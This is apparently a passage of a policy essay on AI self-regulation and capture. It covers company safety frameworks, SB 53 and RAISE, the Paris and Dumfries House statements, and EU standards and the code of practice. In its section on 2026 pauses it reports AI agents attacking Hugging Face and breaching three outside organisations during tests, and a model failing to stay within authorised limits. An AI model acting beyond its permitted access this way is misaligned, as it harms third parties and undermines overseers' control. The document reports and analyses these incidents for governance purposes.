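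The Gujarat reforms also dealt with auditors who invented numbers, whereas CSTB measured the cassette panel accurately and Arconic hid the result. A randomly assigned laboratory would have got the same result, and Arconic could still have hidden it. Secrecy also lets a manufacturer repeat a test until it passes. If a wall passes a fire test one time in four, a company that pays for five tests has a 76 percent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.75⁵). Customers who saw only the pass would be misled even if every report were honest. The remedy is to send all results, including failures, directly to the certifier or regulator, as the inquiry's proposal for a full testing history would do. Companies that test their own AI models can also choose which results to publish.

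Rechecking works best when there is something definite to measure. A second team can sample the same wastewater outlet a few days later, and a laboratory can burn another panel if it knows exactly how the first one was mounted. It is much harder to recheck an opinion, such as whether a company's safety management is adequate. This will be a problem for some of the work proposed for independent auditors of AI developers.

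Random assignment also costs more when an auditor needs months to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, giving the example of financial accounts. Staying for several years gives an auditor more time to learn the business, but also to become friendly with the people who run it.

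## AI companies' own principles and safety frameworks

British cladding makers chose which fire tests to run and which results to show, but government guidance set the grade their products had to reach. American AI companies had no official grade to reach until 2026. They wrote their own rules, tested their own models against them and decided how to respond to the results. Those rules have become more specific over the past decade, and two states have passed laws to enforce them, but companies still write most of the content.

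### Principles and the charge of ethics washing

Between 2016 and 2019 many organisations published principles for AI. Roger Clarke, an Australian researcher on technology policy, scored 22 sets of principles by counting how many items on a list of 50 each one at least modestly reflected. His collection includes texts from the European Parliament, a global trade-union federation, a technology trade association and Google. The scores measure how much each text covers, not whether anyone followed it.

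Google published its principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, set out seven objectives in *AI at Google* (2018) and listed four uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the deciding reason.

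Critics called such ethical promises "ethics washing", meaning that companies published them to look responsible or to persuade governments that laws weren't needed. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger described an example in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). He sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had 52 members, only four of them ethicists. He and a colleague drafted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. By his account, industry representatives and some other members insisted on removing the phrase, and the final guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead.

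Unlike most allegations of capture, Metzinger's can be checked against a surviving earlier draft, though it is one member's account. In 2024, despite the softer guidelines, the European Union's AI Act banned some of the practices on the list, including certain kinds of social scoring.

Companies also hired staff to put their principles into practice. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who did this work or had done it in the previous three years. Their main problem was a lack of authority, since product teams owned the products and ethics staff had to persuade them to make changes. Staff succeeded most often when they could present a change as preparation for regulation or as ordinary quality control. Other concerns, such as speculative harms to society, were much harder to act on. The study relied on what staff believed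 and did not check the products themselves. But if staff did succeed by pointing to coming regulation, the effect of a company's principles probably depended partly on the expectation of future laws.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue from its AI principles. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained in *Responsible AI* (2025) that there was now a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer rule out weapons work.

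Google kept its 2018 pledge for more than six years. By the time it dropped the pledge, OpenAI had removed its own blanket ban on military use and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies, so keeping it meant giving up business that rivals could take. This doesn't count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because Google changed its own promise, not a public rule, but it left anyone who had treated the pledge as a substitute for a law without either.

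### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release with outside help, to protect model weights, and to report publicly what their models could and couldn't do. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Nine more companies joined over the next year.

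In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 52 percent, and OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

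The rubric measured disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The low figure for weights may therefore reflect a lack of disclosure more than poor security. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a public promise gives no accountability unless the company also discloses, in a form others can verify, how it is keeping that promise.

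At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The commitments were more demanding than the White House ones. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

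In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies that had published frameworks. All 12 were among the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later. The other 8 had published nothing that METR counted. One of the 12, Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced only a draft covering unspecified future models by the deadline.

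The Paris summit did nothing about the missing frameworks. In her Bloomberg column *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* (2025), Parmy Olson complained that the summit's 799-word statement dealt mainly with economic opportunity. She thought governments should have turned the earlier promises into requirements to run safety tests before release and share the results.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model shows how hard voluntary promises are to enforce. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had labelled the March version "experimental", replied that it was honouring them. The commitments did not define when a model counts as released, and no organisation had the authority to decide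 who was right.

### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks have the same four parts. A capability threshold describes something a model could do that would make it dangerous. An evaluation checks whether the model can do it. If it can, the company must put safeguards in place, and a decision-maker judges whether they are good enough.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards in place, such as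 filters that block dangerous requests. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because insiders could misuse it or thieves could take it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A board committee can overrule the leadership.

The company has some discretion at every step. Suppose it treats a cyber threshold as crossed when a model completes 50 of 100 difficult hacking tasks, and the model completes 42. The company picked the tasks, set the pass mark, and decided what software tools to give the model. With better tools, the same model might complete 55. The committee that chose 150 kilograms for a ladder rung had similar discretion, but here one company makes all the choices and no outside party has to approve them.

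Some thresholds can't be converted into a score. In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both findings can be true, since a model that helps with known weapons may not help with new ones. But the line between them depends heavily on expert judgement, and the experts worked for the company or at its invitation.

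### When a promise becomes expensive

A safety framework places little burden on a company until a model approaches a threshold or a rival gets ahead. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly announce that it is lowering its safeguards and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

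OpenAI's reason is that one company's safeguards have limited effect when dangerous help is available elsewhere. Suppose two developers both have weak safeguards, and 1,000 people want a model's help with an attack. Of these, 900 can use either developer's model, 50 can use only the first and 50 can use only the second. If the first developer tightens its safeguards alone, it stops 50 people. If both do, they stop all 1,000. Each developer can truthfully say that acting alone would achieve little, so neither acts. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival is also weak, because it ties the minimum to the least careful developer in the market.

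Anthropic made a larger change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company set out safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities advanced faster than it could build the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

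Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. It had hoped its policy would lead to similar rules for everyone, but governments moved more slowly than it expected. It also thought that no company could put some of the stronger safeguards in place alone, such as protecting model weights from a determined foreign government. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

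This argument has merit, and it applies Mancur Olson's free-rider problem to pauses. A company that pauses alone bears the whole cost, while its rivals and the public share the benefit. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the pledge in 2023, and a pledge of this kind is meant to hold despite competition. A pause that applies only when a company is comfortably ahead will rarely apply, since rivals have often been within a few months of each other. The company also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead.

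### Pauses in 2026

Companies held back work in 2026, in some cases at considerable cost. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is probably the best evidence that a framework can work as written, because OpenAI had promised to protect Critical models during development and it acted before it was certain that Astra had reached that level.

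Other pauses followed accidents. In July a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), in September OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

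Anthropic paused six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so a company can stop without a written promise. Both companies also had their own reasons to pause. Their systems had damaged other businesses, which exposed them to lawsuits and investigations, and another incident would have been worse. Chemical companies in Responsible Care seem to have cut accidents, which cost them money, more readily than pollution, which mostly hurt other people. A pause after an embarrassing breach looks more like cutting accidents, so it is weaker evidence that a company would stop for a danger that had not yet hurt anyone and that rivals were ignoring.

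The companies also decided how long to stop and what would count as fixed. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators embedded in the companies and for industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress. His call for coordination fits the reasons Anthropic gave for version 3.0. If pausing alone is pointless, somebody has to arrange a joint pause, and an agreement among competitors to slow down may raise antitrust questions unless a government supervises it.

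### Laws that enforce a company's own document

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

The act covers catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false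 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

| Part of the framework | What the company still decides | What SB 53 adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability threshold** | Which level of danger triggers action | It must publish how it defines and assesses thresholds |
| **Evaluation** | Which tests to run, and whether to use outsiders | It must publish a summary of the results when it releases a model |
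| **Safeguard** | Which protections to use, and how strong | It must apply the ones it has described |
| **Decision-maker** | Who can approve or stop a release | It must publish its internal governance, and employees can report dangers |

The biggest addition is a duty for companies to follow their own frameworks. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a claim for deceiving customers, but now California can take it to court. The reporting rules also give the state information that companies used to keep to themselves, which is important given that Arconic concealed a fire test. The rules don't completely prevent concealment, because developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

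SB 53 prohibits a company from breaking the commitments in its current safety framework, but the company can change the framework first. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. The act was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, and nothing in it required Anthropic to keep the pledge.

The duty to comply may also discourage precise promises. A promise such as "We will not train a model above this threshold until an outside laboratory has approved our security" is easy to break, and the breach is easy to prove, while "We will consider appropriate security measures" is almost impossible to break. A company's lawyers will usually prefer the vaguer wording, much as Responsible Care's members promised "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. Publishing the frameworks does at least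 let critics compare them, and a company may find noticeably vague commitments awkward to defend.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest developer the main duties cover, and 0.005 percent for a company earning $20 billion a year. Several violations would cost more, but the publicity from a lawsuit and the internal documents it would reveal probably deter companies more than the money does.

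New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers and issue annual reports. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office could be the most useful difference, because someone has to read the frameworks and notice when a company departs from one.

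### Whether companies weakened the two laws

Both states had considered stronger rules before settling on their final laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 came the following year, and its drafters removed a requirement for outside audits before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said it would write into law practices that the leading developers already followed.

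New York's legislature passed a version of RAISE in June 2025 that barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December, and the final version dropped the ban and greatly reduced the fines.

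The second and third questions of the capture test can be answered fairly well, because the companies' opposition is well documented and both laws moved in the direction most of them wanted. The first is harder to answer. A ban on "unreasonable" risk sounds better for the public than a duty to publish, but nobody has agreed how to measure that risk, and a court would have had to judge it after the fact. A requirement for outside audits would be easier to defend as the better rule, because it doesn't depend on deciding how much risk is acceptable.

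Explanations other than industry pressure also fit. Some academic researchers opposed SB 1047 because they feared it would hurt open research. Newsom objected that it singled out the most expensive models and ignored dangerous uses of smaller ones. An expert group he then appointed recommended transparency, with some independent verification. In New York, Hochul wanted rules that matched California's, and in December 2025 President Donald Trump had signed an order directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws. Industry pressure probably contributed to both outcomes, more clearly in New York, where only months separate the bill the legislature passed from the law that replaced it. Any capture here would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the public seems better off with the two laws than without them.

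The laws are unlikely to shut out small competitors, because the main duties start at $500 million in revenue. A company nearing that figure would have to write a framework, which costs very little compared with training a model. But SB 53 requires each developer to explain how it takes account of industry best practices, and some of those are published by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' organisation. If courts and regulators come to treat the Forum's guidance as the normal level of care, the Forum will become something like a standards body, but without ANSI's rules on balance and objections.

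### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two international statements at the end of 2026 returned to voluntary promises. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November with executives of ten companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations also signed, including LawZero and SaferAI.

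The developers promised to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to build in ways to shut the models down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays when AI causes large-scale harm. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository.

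The French presidency described the call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response, but 20 companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, and much of the Paris text repeats them. The repository is the most promising new element. Wang and colleagues had to piece together each company's record from whatever it chose to disclose, and results in one format would make that work much easier and gaps easier to spot. A company could still withhold an unflattering result by calling it sensitive.

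The French presidency's statement included no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but their leaders were not among the six who signed that day. Google and Meta had joined a voluntary accord with the White House in September. Companies can therefore choose which promises to make, and the strictest terms may attract the fewest signatures.

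The Dumfries House Principles came out on 4 December at a Buckingham Palace reception. King Charles III had gathered AI executives in September at Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private talks between leaders, then ran confidential discussions on the text. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped to develop the principles. Government officials and academics also took part.

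The ten principles are broad. They call for AI that serves people and the environment and is "safe, honest and transparent by design". Some go further than most company statements. Developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted by The National. Only humans may decide to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or liberty. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) adds that international agreements should set red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems.

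The Dumfries House principle on killing is weaker than Google's 2018 promise not to design weapons at all. A company can follow the Dumfries House text and still build a weapon, provided a person makes the decision to fire. The text's wording on liability could matter more. If judges or legislators adopted it, companies that helped write it would find it hard to argue that developers bear no responsibility for what users do.

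Press accounts disagree about whether the companies committed to anything. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them signatories, citing the BBC. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, found no list of signatories in the text of the principles and no means of enforcement. Freedom Bunker reports that royal sources treated the companies' part in the drafting and attendance at the reception as voluntary support. Ditchley has said the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

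Neither document passes the third question of the capture test, because no existing rule shifted. There is little sign so far that these promises are heading off laws, a concern critics raised about the 2018 principles. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended the Buckingham Palace reception and wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned for AI regulation, welcomed the principles but said the companies could no longer carry on as if they decide what happens, according to Antena 3's *Giganții AI s-au întâlnit cu Regele Charles și au convenit 10 reguli*.

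The confidential drafting would make any capture hard to detect. The king spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but did not say who had disagreed or about what. ANSI's rules would have required a public draft and written answers to objections. If the G20 agreement borrows the Dumfries House wording, governments will be working from a text whose earlier drafts only the participants have seen.

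## The European Union's AI code of practice and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets legal duties directly, whereas California holds companies to safety frameworks they write themselves. But the Act leaves most of the detail to standards and a code of practice. Under Article 40, European standards bodies write harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 56, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, arranges the code of practice for general-purpose models.

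The code of practice and the harmonised standards are both voluntary. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, as makers of machines and toys do. Following the code is a recognised way to show compliance, but it does not give a company that presumption. Companies that the Act regulates have contributed to both the code and the standards.

### Who votes and who writes

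CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, a joint committee on AI, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It replaced that request with an amended one in 2025, after the Act became law.

Experts draft the standards in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations vote on the standards after each country's standards body, such as DIN in Germany, has settled its position in a committee of its own members. Four European organisations, representing trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses, get EU money to take part but cannot vote.

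A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed by the national committee, but also has influence over that position. One expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, and then realising that they all had the same line manager.

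Influence over the standards also depends less on formal membership than on having time to do the work. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. A few well-funded experts can therefore write the text that everyone else has to amend.

### Two counts of the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added people whom other members' posts or conference programmes described as taking part. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

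The group acknowledged that the list was incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to appear online, but that seems doubtful, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant gains little from it.

The European Commission rebutted this criticism in February 2026, in its answers to questions from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire, launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that only members can open, and the Commission gave no response rate. In January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate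 Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

Both counts could be right if "independents" includes self-employed consultants. If all 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample counted as independent, the company share would fall from 55 to 38 percent. But not all of them should, since some worked for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, which have AI companies among their clients. ANSI would classify such consultants by who pays them to attend, but JTC 21's consultants don't have to disclose this publicly.

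The Commission also noted that the small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk management and quality management, and that the trade unions' organisation leads the task group on inclusiveness. It said that the EU gives the consumer organisation about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' organisation €366,000 for all their standards work. This is a real improvement on the committees that set chemical limits, where workers had no such place, but it still leaves a few people to follow dozens of documents.

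Outsiders can't check much of the committee's work. Its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else took part in unofficial discussions, and its platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission told the Ombudsman that drafts and minutes are not yet EU law, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that makes AI systems.

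That is a fair objection to the ban, but publishing the names of members' employers would exclude nobody. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied either. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting about whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

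### Why fundamental rights are hard to standardise

Harmonised standards have traditionally dealt with physical safety, such as whether a toy catches fire. The AI Act also uses them to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The Act requires providers to reduce a high-risk system's risks to an "acceptable" level but does not define that level.

Suppose a company uses AI to shortlist job applicants from two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second meet the job's requirements. A tool that makes no mistakes shortlists those 70 people. People who think fairness means treating equally qualified applicants alike will call the tool fair, while people who think both groups should have the same chance of an interview will call it biased, perhaps because past discrimination kept the second group from getting the qualifications.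 An engineer can write a test for either view but cannot determine by measurement which one the law should adopt.

*Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, describes the resulting dilemma. A standards body arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer such questions itself. It could wait for people with opposing interests to agree, but that may be impossible.

Committees tend to avoid the problem by standardising procedures. A standard can list the steps a company must take to look for bias without saying how much bias is too much. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, said a company could tick every box and the harm could still be there. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chairman, said the focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Responsible Care's codes had the same weakness.

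The Commission says it checks the resulting standards. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed every draft. They check whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether others could repeat its tests, and whether its requirements concern the product rather than the company's competence. The European Parliament and national governments can also object to a standard after the Commission has cited it. This is more supervision than OSHA gave the chemical limits it copied in 1971. But the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law, which requires only that the remaining risks be judged "acceptable".

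### The dispute over ISO 42001

Big technology companies wanted Europe to reuse international standards. One standard for every market saves money for companies that sell worldwide, and companies have even more influence in ISO and IEC, where the European consumer and union organisations have no guaranteed place. The main dispute was over ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also the JTC 21 editor for the European standard on the same subject.

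An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. Other members objected that it dealt with organisations, whereas the Act deals with products. Risk in the ISO standard also means risk to the organisation, which a company may weigh against opportunity and profit, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. An employer using the ISO idea could decide to keep a biased hiring tool because the savings outweighed the likely lawsuits.

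The committee eventually agreed to write its own standard, going through the international one line by line. The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act. So the companies lost on the main point, but the dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year.

### How late standards delayed the law

The Act originally applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. By February 2026 it had not cited any, and it told the Ombudsman that it was concerned and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

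In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up by letting a small drafting group finish the most delayed texts and allowing standards to skip a final vote if they did well in public consultation. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. These steps save months but disadvantage the members with the least time, since a union with one specialist probably can't read 200 comments in a fortnight, which a large company can do.

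In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. It argued mainly that companies could not reasonably comply without standards. The duties would start once standards or other guidance were ready, or on final deadlines if they were not.

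The Parliament and national governments kept those deadlines as fixed dates. Most high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a 12-month delay. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the first high-risk duties had been due to apply.

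The argument for delay has some merit, because a small company making software for schools can't easily work out what "appropriate" accuracy means and would have had to pay lawyers to guess. But the duties never legally depended on the standards, and Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it did not plan to do so. Once the law's start depends on a private committee's progress, anyone who wants the law to start later has a reason to let the committee work slowly.

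### Whether the standards were captured

The public needed standards that arrived on time and measured harm to people. Companies sent more experts than anyone else and pushed for an international standard that met neither need well. Their actions are fairly well documented, though many accounts come from anonymous participants who spoke to a campaign group.

It is much harder to show that the rule changed. The clearest attempt to change its content failed, and when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, there were no final texts to compare with earlier drafts. The rule was delayed by 12 to 16 months, and companies had openly asked for a delay. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that technology companies slowed the committee on purpose to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no document or admission to support this.

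The delay also has ordinary explanations. The Commission asked for the standards more than a year before the Act was final. Nobody had written standards for fundamental rights before, and a committee that works by consensus takes longer when its members disagree about values. Elected politicians, who also worried about European competitiveness, voted for the postponement. Weakening capture is possible here, mainly through the delay, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The industry benefited from the late standards, but benefit alone doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

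### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Act relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models, partly because the rules for those models applied from August 2025 and standards would have taken too long. The Commission appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 participants could comment on the experts' drafts.

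The drafting of the code differed from the work of a standards committee because the participants did not vote. The chairs wrote the text, and no group of companies could block or pass it. A company that disliked the draft could argue, lobby governments or threaten not to sign.

The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

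### External evaluation in four versions

Throughout the drafting, companies and campaigners disagreed about whether outsiders must test the most powerful models.

| Version | What companies had to do | Documented reactions |
|---|---|---|
| **First draft, November 2024** | Involve independent experts before and after release, in fairly general terms | |
| **Second draft, December 2024** | Give outside evaluators, on request, time, engineering help, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access | Microsoft: far beyond existing practice |
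| **Third draft, March 2025** | Get an outside assessment before release, with exemptions for companies with enough internal expertise and for "similarly safe" models | Microsoft: make it optional. WITNESS: too many exemptions |
| **Final code, July 2025** | Get an outside evaluation before release, unless the model is similarly safe or the company searched early and found nobody qualified | CCIA Europe: code still disproportionate |

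The table can name Microsoft because German law requires lobbyists to file papers they send to the government. Microsoft's entry in the German lobby register, the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that the company sent the German economy ministry its comments on the second draft on 10 February 2025 and its comments on the third on 8 April. Participants' comments to the chairs on the third draft had been due by 30 March. Google's entry, the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), lists six papers, totalling 130 pages, sent to three German ministries and to members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025.

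In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected that the draft went far beyond developers' practice of giving a few selected evaluators access under strict security rules. Microsoft proposed counting other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as rewards for people who report flaws. The third draft let companies with enough in-house expertise avoid outside assessment. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, called this a weakening and wanted the exemptions closed.

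Microsoft still thought the third draft was too strict. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional, and to encourage it only when the model posed new risks compared with existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors.

The final code kept outside evaluation compulsory but included two of Microsoft's conditions as exemptions, for models that add no new risk and for companies that can't find an evaluator. It dropped the exemption for in-house expertise, which would have suited the largest developers best. The chairs also tightened the "similarly safe" exemption. A new model qualifies only if it does no better on relevant tests, apart from measurement error, than a model that has already been through the process. A company therefore can't release a series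 of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, and compare each one only with its predecessor. After release, companies must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

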